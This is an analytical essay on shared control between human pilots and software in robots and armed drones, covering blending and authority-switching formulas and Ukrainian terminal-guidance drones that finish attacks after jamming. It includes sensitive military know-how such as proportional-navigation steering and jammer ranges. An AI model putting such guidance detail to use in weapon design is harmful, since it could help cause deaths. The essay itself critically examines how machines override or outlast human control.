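Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, compared an early guidance system from the United States Air Force to a ruler. A ruler helps people draw straighter lines, faster and with less need to watch the pencil. A virtual fixture is a similar guide that the pilot feels or hears, although it doesn't physically exist at the robot's end. Rosenberg imagined a surgeon operating from a distance, with an invisible surface inside the patient to stop the scalpel from cutting too deep.

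His test equipment was an early mirrored machine. The pilot wore an exoskeleton on the upper body, and a robot arm elsewhere in the laboratory copied the position of the pilot's right hand. The task was to pull a peg out of one hole and push it into another. Rosenberg rated the difficulty with Fitts's law, a standard formula in the study of human movement:

difficulty = log₂(2A/W)

A is the distance to the target and W is the room for error, in this case the difference between the widths of the peg and the hole. Moving a peg 16 centimetres into a hole with half a centimetre to spare scores 6 bits. Moving a thinner peg 4 centimetres, with 1.25 centimetres to spare, scores about 2.7 bits.

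The exoskeleton could not push back in this first study, so Rosenberg placed real acrylic sheets in front of the pilot, out of view. When the pilot's hand met a sheet, the pilot felt as though a wall stood in front of the distant peg board. Eight people tried eight arrangements, from a shelf at the height of the holes to a funnel that narrowed towards the target. Two of the arrangements added sounds. The guides improved performance by as much as 70 per cent.

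Inside the funnel, the pilot's hand could take any path, and the robot copied it. This appeals to anyone who wants it to be clear who aimed a weapon, because the guide acts on the pilot and does not change the command. The robot still did not copy the pilot exactly. The task was very hard without force feedback, so software kept the peg level with the holes and square to the board.

Guides of this kind can also make up for delay. In a second study, *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1993), six people did the peg task with delays of up to 450 milliseconds.

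| Delay | Average time without a guide | Average time with the best guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 s | 1.04 s |
| 250 ms | 1.73 s | 1.08 s |
| 450 ms | 1.84 s | 1.06 s |

Without a guide, people moved the peg to the hole and then waited for the picture to catch up, much as Sheridan and Ferrell had seen in the 1960s. A guide let them feel without delay that they were in the right place, because it was on their side of the link.

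Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the unguided test came on the third day and the best guide on the sixth, but it is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. On the fourth day, when people had only a surface to rest the idle left hand on, the longer delay still added 43 per cent to their times. On the fifth day, when they had a guide for the working hand, the same delay added 2 per cent.

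However, the guide responded without delay only because it used no new information from the robot's end. The holes never moved, so surfaces set up in advance stayed correct. A guide that led the pilot's arm towards a running man would have to change with every new picture, so it would be as delayed as the picture. Somebody also has to decide where the surfaces go. Rosenberg suggested that pilots could design their own guides on the spot, but in combat they would rarely have time. If software placed a funnel in front of one person and not another, it would already have partly chosen the target.

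Guides can also act on the machine's movement instead of the pilot's hand. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, describe guides that help a person carry out a structured task and others that keep a robot out of dangerous areas. A common way to build the first sort is to split the pilot's command into a part along the preferred path, h₁, and a part across it, h₂. The machine then carries out

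u = h₁ + c·h₂

where c is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a pilot is flying along a street with c set at 0.2 and commands a sideways speed of one metre per second towards an alley. The drone drifts towards it at 0.2 metres per second, so the pilot has to lean five times as far to make the turn at the intended speed. If c is zero, no amount of leaning will work and the guide has become a machine veto. Some designers would keep certain limits of this kind even during an override, which is part of the later argument about machines that refuse commands.

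A pilot can also feel software intervening through a force on the hand. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Bernard (2025) had 20 people steer groups of simulated four-rotor drones while software kept the drones close enough together, and sufficiently in view of one another's cameras, to work as a group. The steering handle pushed back in proportion to the software's corrections. When people steered one drone directly and the rest followed, this feedback significantly shortened the task. When they pulled several drones along by a virtual elastic band, the feedback made them feel more effective but did not significantly change their times.

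The beginner on Birdly had no such signal when software overruled him. A push on the hands might have told him.

### Averaging the two commands

Blending combines the commands inside the machine. If h is the pilot's command, m is the machine's and α is the pilot's share of the authority, the machine carries out

u = αh + (1 − α)m

α is the pilot's share of control, from 0 (software only) to 1 (pilot only). If the two commands are nearly the same, averaging them does little harm and may help. For example, when α is 0.5 and the software's command is steady, a tremor in the pilot's hand has half its usual effect.

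Averaging fails when there are two good ways of doing something and the pilot and the software choose different ones. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a pole five metres ahead. The pilot steers left at 2 metres per second, while the software steers right at the same speed. Counting left as negative, with α at 0.5, the sideways command is

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0

and the drone flies straight into the pole, although either command alone would have missed it.

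A less even split may not help. The drone reaches the pole in half a second, so either command alone would move it one metre sideways, assuming it could change direction instantly. If it needs half a metre to clear the pole, it hits the pole at any α between 0.25 and 0.75. Xu and colleagues had their humanoid use a single learned movement for much the same reason.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared blending with other methods on a robot arm. A neural network steered the arm using camera pictures and a written instruction, but it usually failed without help. Fourteen people used a game controller to correct it on tasks such as stacking cups and putting objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also did the tasks on a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. In the three shared methods, the network had full control whenever the person let go of the stick.

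When the person pushed the stick, one method gave them complete control of the arm's movement, and another averaged the two commands equally. The third changed each command's share according to how closely the two agreed in direction. The last two columns of the table give people's reported workload, from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success, simulated | Success, real | Workload, simulated | Workload, real |
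|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Person takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Share depends on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

In simulation, the equal blend was no more successful than the person alone. Zhou and colleagues think it did not reduce people's workload because one of the tasks required them to keep moving the arm in the opposite direction to the network's command, much like the pilot steering left of the pole. On the real arm, all three shared methods had significantly higher success rates than the person alone. Takeover had the highest, and no one ranked working alone as the best method.

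The method based on agreement avoids a deadlock when the commands are exactly opposed. Written as the pilot's share, its formula is

α = 1/(1 + e^(6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. If they point in opposite directions, c is −1 and the pilot gets 99.8 per cent of the authority. If they point the same way, c is 1 and the software gets 99.8 per cent.

For the drone approaching the pole, this rule would reduce the pilot's share of control to 0.4 per cent, because both commands include 10 metres per second of forward speed and c is therefore about 0.92. The drone would pass the pole safely on the right. But if the pilot had steered left because a child was standing on the right, the software would have overridden the pilot on the only point where their commands differed. Comparing just the sideways parts of the commands would have given the pilot almost all the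 authority, so a designer who chooses what to compare also decides whose command prevails.

Zhou's team did not blend the person's and the network's commands to open or close the gripper. Blending would have made little sense, because a gripper is normally either holding an object or not. The same applies to a trigger, because a decision to fire cannot be partial. After a person opened or closed the real gripper, the network could not reverse this for five seconds. That rule is reasonable for picking up cups, but on a weapon it would give the software control of the trigger again after five seconds.

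### Changing the share as the machine becomes less sure

A fixed share of control stays the same even when the software becomes less reliable. In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) reduced the software's share when its perception became uncertain. Their robot arm hangs from a cable on a platform that propellers hold steady. The pilot moves a second arm on the ground, and the airborne arm copies it. They designed the system for oil refineries, where pipes are hard to reach and a faulty valve can kill the person operating it.

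To find a valve, a neural network matches a three-dimensional scan against a stored model of the site. The software then estimates how far its answer might be from the truth. It adds up the variance in each direction of position and rotation and compares the total with a threshold β, which the researchers set at the upper end of the values they obtained in normal conditions. The rule is

α = 1 if the uncertainty is greater than β, otherwise α = ½

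When α is ½, the pilot's and the software's commands each pull the arm towards a target like a spring. If the springs are equally stiff, the arm settles halfway between the targets. A pilot who wants the arm ten centimetres from where the software is pulling it must move 20 centimetres. The pilot feels the software's pull through the arm on the ground and can adjust the share with a foot pedal. A headset shows the current share and the software's confidence.

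Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control tried to grasp a valve they could not see directly. With ordinary video and no force feedback, 13 succeeded, and the average time was 160 seconds. With a headset and force feedback but no help from the software, 14 succeeded, and the average time was 149 seconds. With shared control, all 15 succeeded, and the average time was 62 seconds, so most of the time saved came from the software's help.

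The researchers then made the perception fail by adding random noise to the scan. All 15 people still succeeded when the software gave up its share of control, taking 78 seconds on average. When the software kept its share, only six succeeded, averaging 335 seconds. To avoid breaking the robot, the researchers imitated the failure in the second condition by shaking the guidance back and forth ten times a second. They think a real failure could have been worse.

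This is good evidence for letting the share vary, but the software was equipped to recognise this failure. The researchers had already checked its uncertainty estimate on the same kind of noise. An enemy would prefer to cause a failure that the software doesn't detect. For example, a convincing decoy could produce a clean scan and a confident wrong answer, and α would stay at ½.

The rule also works only if the pilot can do the job alone, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. That may be a safe assumption in a refinery, but on a battlefield, smoke that disrupts the scanner may also block the camera. The pilot would then get full authority just as the camera image became useless.

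Software can also be uncertain about what the pilot wants. In Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, 20 people used a game controller to pick items out of a container with a robot arm at an Amazon laboratory. Software watched their eyes and the movement of the arm and gave each of six possible targets a probability bᵢ. It then calculated

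H = −Σᵢ bᵢ log bᵢ / log 6

This measure of uncertainty, H, is 1 when all six targets are equally likely and 0 when the software is sure of one. H is also the pilot's share of control, so the software takes over gradually as the pilot's intention becomes clearer. Genua and colleagues argue that this is less disorienting than a sudden switch. Compared with two earlier forms of shared control, their method cut the time to retrieve an item by at least 61 per cent and steering by at least 60 per cent. They did not compare it with a person working alone.

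The formula would be troubling if the targets were people. If the software has narrowed six people down to two who are equally likely, H is 0.39, so the software has most of the authority even though it has not identified the pilot's target. Leaving aside obstacles and speed limits, it would pull towards the midpoint between the two people.

Using the pilot's gaze to infer intent creates another problem. A pilot trying to decide whether a man is surrendering will look at him closely, and software built for picking up groceries would treat that look as evidence that the pilot had chosen him as the target.

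### Handing over complete control

Switching avoids the problem with the pole because only one command takes effect at a time. The drone goes left or right, depending on who has control. The designer must then decide when to switch control.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a rule for sharing control between a human and a robot. It puts the human on the loop, to intervene when that seems worthwhile. The United States Air Force partly funded the work.

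The rule compares costs. In their example, a drone has to descend to a set height, and the cost rises with its error and with the effort of controlling it. Let V_H be the expected cost from now on if the human has control, and V_A the expected cost if the machine has it. The difference,

D = V_A − V_H

is the advantage of human control. Taking over has a cost h, which covers things such as the mental effort of switching attention. If the machine takes part in an agreed handover, that adds a cost a.

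The last ingredient is p, the chance that an attempted override takes effect. Banik and Hovakimyan describe it as the human's readiness to intervene, which trust, workload and the importance of the task may all influence. While the machine has control, there are three sensible choices:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | V_A |
| Attempt an override | h + pV_H + (1 − p)V_A |
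| Agree on a handover to the human | h + a + V_H |

An attempted override costs h whether it works or not, and it gains D only with probability p. It is therefore better than leaving the machine in control when

D > h/p

In their example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. The model multiplies these penalties by the square of the drone's error, so the figures are useful only relative to one another. If p is 0.7, human control needs an advantage of 0.43 to justify an override. If p is 0.3, the advantage has to be 1.0, because most attempts will fail and still carry a penalty.

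An agreed handover always works but costs an extra 0.2. It becomes better than an override when D is greater than a/(1 − p), which is 0.67 if p is 0.7. An override is therefore the cheapest choice when the advantage lies between 0.43 and 0.67. As p falls, this range gets narrower, and it disappears when

p = h/(h + a) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

Below this critical value, attempting an override is never the lowest-cost choice. Based on total cost, an agreed handover is worthwhile once D exceeds 0.5, but it needs the machine's cooperation. The pilot's authority is better protected once the pilot has control, because the machine cannot take it back unless the pilot agrees.

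This complicates the argument that shared control is acceptable because the pilot can always override the machine. The model includes an override, but a pilot who followed the model would override only when doing so was fairly likely to work. A less reliable pilot would need the machine to agree.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated three-second descent, divided into 30 steps. They set p at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest. A second control program stood in for the human and brought the drone to its target faster but with more effort. They compared Flip-Team with three simpler strategies, averaging the costs over 1,000 runs.

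| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

By these figures, the rule saved 6 per cent compared with constant human control and 11 per cent compared with constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 per cent, which the table does not support. The 6 per cent saving is small enough that different guesses about the burden of a handover might remove it.

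Switching on error alone did worse than leaving either controller in charge throughout. That strategy gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off and took it back when the error shrank, without considering whether the switch was worthwhile. But in Zhou's trial, takeover worked well on the real arm, where a person decided when to step in. Together, the results are evidence against using a crude signal to change who is in control, but they don't weaken the case for letting the pilot override the machine.

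The simulation also made handovers much easier than they would be for a person. Control switched almost twice in three seconds, and each switch took a tenth of a second. Even a pilot who is already flying responds more slowly than that, and one who has not been flying must first work out what the machine is doing. Experiments discussed later, on how well people notice a machine's errors, suggest that assuming such easy handovers is optimistic.

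A working system would also have to estimate p. One of the methods that Banik and Hovakimyan propose updates the estimate at each step:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × s

Here s is 1 if the human has just overridden the machine and 0 if not, and λ controls how slowly the estimate changes. If λ is 0.9 and the estimate starts at 0.7, two steps without an override bring it down to 0.57, which is below the critical value. A pilot who doesn't intervene because the machine is flying well gets the same score as one who is asleep.

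Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the human when the estimate is low. If the estimate stays high, they suggest the human may be intervening too much and designers might look for ways to build trust in the machine. This advice is reasonable for holding a drone at the right height, but a pilot who keeps stopping an armed drone's attacks may have noticed something the software missed, and encouraging that pilot to trust the machine could get people killed.

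### What the cost leaves out when the task is lethal

A cost function needs a fixed definition of success. For a drone diving at a soldier, the obvious measure is how far it is from hitting him. If he raises his hands, the drone should miss, but that measure counts a miss as the worst possible result. The calculated advantage of human control would therefore be lowest when the pilot most needed to take over. A designer could add a large penalty for killing someone who is surrendering, but the software would then have to recognise surrender, which is one of the judgements people wanted a pilot to make.

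A designer could instead assign a numerical penalty to any wrongful killing and leave the details to the pilot. Suppose that leaving the machine in control adds one chance in 10,000 of a wrongful killing, and that the designer sets the penalty at 1,000 on the scale used for handovers. The expected penalty is 0.1. With p at 0.7, an override needs an advantage of 0.43, so if nothing else favours the human, the machine should keep control under the model. If the penalty is 10,000, the expected penalty is 1.0 and the human should take control. The designer has therefore settled the matter long before the attack, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about who should die.

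Treating a wrongful killing as infinitely bad wouldn't solve this. It would give permanent control to either the pilot or the machine, whichever was less likely to kill wrongly, however small the difference, and that might be the machine.

The model's choice of what to weigh is also flawed. It treats the pilot and the machine as a team with a single shared penalty, and the person they are attacking is not part of that team. The penalty for a handover mostly reflects the pilot's mental effort. Few people would openly defend weighing a pilot's tiredness against a stranger's life, but with a formula they can do it without saying so.

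Shared control also makes responsibility less clear. If control passed between the pilot and the software twice in the three seconds before a shot, or if the aim was an average of the pilot's and the software's, it is harder to say who chose to kill than when a pilot aims and fires without help.

Supporters of shared control can reply that they only want to share movement. The pilot would choose the target and release the weapon, and a calculation like Flip-Team's would determine only whether the pilot or the software flies. This is a good answer for a drone that carries a gun or a bomb with a separate trigger. Software could hold the drone steady in the wind while the pilot studied the person below, and the calculation could not fire the weapon.

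The answer is weaker for a drone that explodes on impact. The pilot attacks by steering it into someone, so sharing the steering over the last few metres also means sharing control over the weapon's release.

It is also difficult to apply to a humanoid that aims a rifle with its arms. One solution would be for the software to control the legs and balance while the arms copied the pilot without any blending. The pilot could still feel a guide like Rosenberg's. But the arms would lose the software's steadiness, and a shooter needs it most there. An army that wanted accurate shots would be tempted to blend control of the arms too.

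All of these arrangements rely on the override arriving in time. It has the same delays as any other command from the pilot, so it may come too late in the last few metres of a dive. If the enemy jams the link, p is zero, and an override is not worth attempting, however large the advantage of human control. The pilot still formally has authority, but the machine will do whatever its designers chose for that situation, which could be turning back or continuing to the target.

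## The case for letting the machine finish an attack the pilot has chosen

The designers of many Ukrainian attack drones let them finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. The pilot marks a target while the radio link still works, and if the enemy jams the link, software steers the drone the rest of the way. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who works as an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, finds this useful because pilots often lose the signal just before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) relays an interview he gave to Business Insider, in which he also stressed that people still choose the targets.

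In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about attacking what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have hit it without the guidance software.

The moral case is that the pilot has already made the decision that matters by looking at the target, judging it a proper one and marking it, and that the rest is steering, which software does well. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that a person chooses the target for TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module, which can carry on alone if the link fails. Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike, and supporters of terminal guidance treat marking the target as that decision.

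### From the mark to the impact

Most of the evidence comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-rotor aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target, where an explosive charge goes off. For *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drone makers told her that VGI-9 was one of the most common guidance systems.

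A pilot using VGI-9 flies the drone to the area by hand, with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a "cruise control" can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. After finding and confirming a target, the pilot switches on the lock, and the drone flies itself to the target. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust its path slightly, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank.

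The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, showed Bondar a similar system. The pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software took over. One algorithm followed the truck's image from frame to frame while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. The module cost between $50 and $100.

The decision can be quick. In one attack described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone lost its signal several times, then the screen showed that it was awaiting confirmation of a target. About six seconds later, the drone had locked on and the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone then flew in without further input.

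To hit something that is moving, the drone has to aim ahead of it. Guided missiles have long used a rule called proportional navigation, which a drone can use too:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration the drone should make, ω is how fast the direction to the target is turning, V is how fast the drone is closing on the target, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If N is 3, the drone is closing at 20 metres per second and the direction is turning by 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second, the drone should accelerate sideways at about 3 metres per second squared. When the direction stops turning, the drone is on a collision course. A single cheap camera can measure ω, which helps to explain the low price.

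The War Zone distinguishes this from a simpler autopilot that only holds the drone's last heading. That might be enough to hit a parked vehicle, but a truck driving across the drone's path at 10 metres per second would be 60 metres from the expected spot after six seconds.

### What jamming costs

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept count of its results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. Ukrainian jamming accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent.

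The link also failed without jamming, because hills and buildings blocked the signal when a drone flew low. Pilots sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there. These attacks were already ending without the pilot's control, and software could have finished them more accurately.

In Jajcay's figures, about 63 of every 100 sorties escaped jamming and interference, and 43 of those 63 hit, a rate of 68 per cent. If immunity to jamming had let the other sorties do equally well, the team's overall hit rate would have risen from 43 to roughly 68 per cent. Guidance that also corrected the pilots' mistakes could have raised it further. But a lock would not have helped a drone that was jammed before its pilot had found a target.

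People who make or use guided drones claim larger improvements.

| Source of the figures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's log of one team's sorties | 43% | – |
| Interviews by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Founder of The Fourth Law, on one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| First ten test launches of TFL-1 | – | 100% |

Several people from different military organisations and companies told CSIS that its figures were right, but interviews are weaker evidence than a trial. The interviewees also put highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so some of the improvement probably comes from making up for poor flying. The 20 and 80 per cent figures come from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, who called them preliminary in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. In the same article, Bondar suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about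 artificial intelligence in drones.

RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that all ten launches hit their targets. That is a good start, but a module that hit only 75 per cent of the time would still do the same in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches.

It is credible that guidance helps attacks succeed, although no one has published a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. David Axe, a journalist who covers the war, argues in Trench Art that guidance had largely solved Jajcay's jamming problem by July 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by longer-range drones in May 2026. This class of drones includes the Hornet, which uses this kind of guidance. The figure doesn't give a hit rate without the number of launches.

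Higher hit rates may also have a humanitarian benefit. At 15 per cent, a unit needs nearly seven launches for each hit, and most of the failures leave an explosive charge somewhere nobody intended. At 75 per cent, it needs one or two. However, these figures count only hits on the intended target, not how often a guided drone struck something else, which is what people worried about civilians would most want to know.

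### A cable instead of software

Fibre-optic drones are another way to get around jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the video and the commands. An enemy cannot jam the fibre, so the pilot can still call off the attack until the last moment that human reactions allow. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the signal gets past obstacles that would block a radio.

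The fibre restricts where the drone can go, because the drone cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling it. If the fibre snags or breaks, the pilot loses control. Jajcay had not used such drones himself, but several pilots he spoke to resisted them. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. By May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while an ordinary FPV drone could cost as little as $350.

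Many units accept these drawbacks. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones grew from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses. The Kyiv Independent had written only four months earlier that Ukraine relied on cable far less than Russia did. Both reports could be true, since the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and may have changed quickly.

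This weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to let software finish the attack. An army that wants to keep the pilot in control can pay for a cable across ten kilometres of open ground. The claim is stronger for the Hornet, which can fly up to 200 kilometres and connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal. Zhluktenko said steep dives and hard turns can point its antenna away from the satellites, so the drone may lose contact with its pilot in the final dive even if nobody is jamming it.

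### When the link drops

Designers can choose among four main responses to a lost link.

| What the drone does | Effect on the pilot's authority | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits | The attack cannot proceed without the pilot | A waiting drone is easy to shoot down, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop |
| Returns | The attack ends, and software chooses the way home | The drone must find its way without the pilot |
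| Continues | The pilot's order stands, but the pilot cannot withdraw it | No person sees what happens near the target |
| Aborts after a time limit | The order stands for a few seconds, then lapses | The drone may give up just short of the target |

Cheap drones may not have all these options. Jajcay's had no compass or satellite receiver to guide them home, and they could not really hover. More expensive drones have more options. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the manufacturer KrattWorks describes a drone that compares the ground below with stored satellite pictures. If it loses satellite navigation, it can return home or fly on through the jamming until the signal comes back. Such a drone could also leave the scene of an abandoned attack.

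If drones stop or return when jammed, anyone with a jammer can cancel the pilot's attack. Drones that continue can still complete the attack, but the pilot can no longer call it off. A soldier who switches on a jammer to protect a truck may therefore remove the pilot's last chance to spare a civilian beside it.

### Ten seconds

Suppose a drone is flying toward a military truck at 20 metres per second. The pilot marks the truck ten seconds before impact, from 200 metres away. Six seconds before impact, at 120 metres, a jammer cuts the link. Three seconds before impact, at 60 metres, a civilian steps out from behind the truck.

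For the first four seconds, the pilot can watch the drone and change the decision, but nobody can during the last three, after the link is lost. If the link had survived, the delays worked out earlier would have taken up 0.5 to 0.9 seconds of those three, leaving the pilot a little over two seconds to recognise the civilian, decide and steer clear. That is tight but possible, so losing the link in this example removes a real chance to save someone.

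| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drone stops or returns on losing the link | It breaks off 120 metres away, before the civilian appears |
| Drone aborts two seconds after losing the link | It breaks off 80 metres away, also before the civilian appears |
| Drone aborts five seconds after losing the link | It starts to break off 20 metres away, probably too late to get clear |
| Drone continues | It hits the truck and probably kills the civilian |
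| Pilot is connected by fibre | The pilot has a little over two seconds to call off the attack |

Under the first two arrangements, the civilian survives only because the drone breaks off the attack before anyone knows there is a reason to. In most attacks no civilian would appear, and the same rules would waste a drone and let the truck escape. Anyone choosing between the arrangements has to weigh many failed attacks against an occasional civilian death. Failed attacks may also lead to deaths, because the soldiers the truck supplies may go on to kill people.

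### What can go wrong after the mark

The timeline applies only if the drone keeps following the right truck. A simple tracker searches each new picture for the patch of pixels that best matches the patch it followed in the previous picture. If the truck drives into shadow, the best match may be a piece of road. Azhnyuk says his company's software avoids this by recognising the object itself, so it can follow a vehicle through shadows or a soldier among trees. But software that recognises trucks may still follow the wrong one if the target goes behind a barn and another truck comes out.

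Recognition software can also change the target when the pilot first marks it. Mex said his system had learned to recognise things such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his mark during the approach, while still two or three kilometres away, the software would adjust to the car. This makes the pilot's job easier, but it also means the software partly decides what the mark refers to. On a road with several cars, it could select one the pilot did not intend.

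The pilot may not have seen the target well either. With a cheap wide-angle camera in which each pixel covers a fifth of a degree, a pixel spans about 70 centimetres at 200 metres, so a standing person is one pixel wide and two or three pixels tall. At 60 metres the same person is about eight pixels tall. A pilot who marks the target before jamming cuts off the video therefore decides from a worse picture than the drone's camera will have a few seconds later. A reconnaissance drone overhead can help, and Jajcay's team usually had one, but the claim that the pilot has already made the important decision still depends on how well the pilot could see when marking the target.

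Software is a poor substitute for that later look. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, notes that these drones still need an operator to identify targets and can't reason well enough to adapt to changes on the battlefield. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares pictures with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. The tracker can still match a soldier who has raised his hands to surrender.

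Armies already use weapons that nobody can call back, which gives supporters a good reply to the complaint that the pilot cannot call back the drone. A mortar bomb may spend 20 seconds or more in the air, and the crew who fired it can do nothing if a civilian walks into the area. Six seconds without a pilot looks short by comparison, and a guided drone is more likely than a mortar bomb to hit what its crew intended.

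The comparison works best for targets that stay still. A mortar crew can consider who is likely to be where they aim, because the bomb lands roughly there, but a guided drone follows its target. VGI-9's makers say it can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and at that speed a truck travels about 130 metres in six seconds. After the link fails, the drone could follow the truck from an empty road into a village.

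### Limits on the software

Designers could deal with some of these problems by limiting how long the drone may fly alone. The drone should apply the limit when the link fails, continuing if it would hit the target within that time and breaking off immediately if not. This avoids the useless late abort in the timeline.

A strict time limit would defeat much of the purpose of guidance, though. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second spends 10 to 15 seconds within that range, and one flying twice as fast spends 5 to 7.5 seconds. With a two-second limit, a jammer of this kind would still defeat nearly every attack. A 15-second limit would allow most attacks to go ahead, but the situation around a target such as a truck can change a lot in that time.

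Makers are extending the time the machine can operate alone. Litnarovych reports in UNITED24 Media, from The Fourth Law's own account, that TFL-1 takes over for the last 500 metres, or 25 seconds at 20 metres per second. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS that its module could operate alone for up to three kilometres, or two and a half minutes at the same speed.

In one test that went much further, a reconnaissance drone photographed a practice target from every side and passed the pictures to an attack drone, which searched for the target by itself. The Kyiv Independent reports that rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it corrected itself and found the target. Its operators did not intervene at any point, and software that works alone for that long is doing more than finishing an attack.

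Limiting the area can help more than limiting the time. Before marking a target, the crew would check that nobody else could reach it before impact. Someone running at three metres per second covers 18 metres in 6 seconds and 75 metres in 25, so the crew has to check a circle with about 17 times the area for the longer flight. They also need to check somewhat beyond the circle to allow for the blast radius. The drone could store the boundary and break off the attack if the target crossed it.

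Such checks are easy on an open airfield. Ukraine says that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on parked Russian aircraft, used artificial intelligence to continue to their targets after losing contact with their pilots. Parked bombers stay in place, and few civilians walk near them. Checks would be harder in a town, where the crew would have to know who was inside the buildings.

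The software could also watch for people near the target and break off if anyone new appeared. In the timeline, it would have nearly three seconds, which is plenty for a drone that doesn't have to wait for a human. But Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a person from a tank but not a soldier from a civilian. A drone attacking a truck would therefore have to break off for anyone who appeared, including the enemy driver climbing out of the cab. The rule would hardly work if the target was a person in a group. An army that accepted the rule would also be accepting that the machine may sometimes break off an attack its pilot ordered.

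An abort is easier to accept if the drone survives it. The Fourth Law has been laboratory-testing software that drops a bomb by itself and then returns control to the pilot. A drone with this software could fly away from a doubtful target with its bomb still on board, whereas an FPV drone that breaks off inside a jammed area will probably crash with its explosive.

### Robots that fire at a verified person

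The July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, would divide an attack similarly, with a human verifying the target before the robot fires. According to Baptista, it also argued that humanoids' missions could evolve "from supporting combat toward primary combat".

The resemblance depends on how long the verification would last and whether the human could withdraw it, neither of which Baptista reports. A drone usually hits or misses within seconds of the pilot marking the target. A robot with a rifle could keep a verified target in memory for an hour, lose sight of him, and then find him wounded or encounter someone who looks like him. Verification would resemble a pilot's approval of a single shot if it expired after two seconds, but with no time limit it would be closer to a standing order to kill.

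Chinese military writers have recognised some of the danger. The South China Morning Post describes a July 2025 PLA Daily analysis, possibly the same article, in which Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned that widespread use of humanoids could cause indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths. A blog's copy of another news report, *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), quotes them as wanting robots that can "suspend and limit excessive use of force".

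The PLA Daily proposal appeared in a newspaper article and is not official policy. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, told reporters that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The proposal might meet that requirement if control means approving the target, but perhaps not if it means being able to stop the shot.

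### A humanoid that loses its pilot in mid-movement

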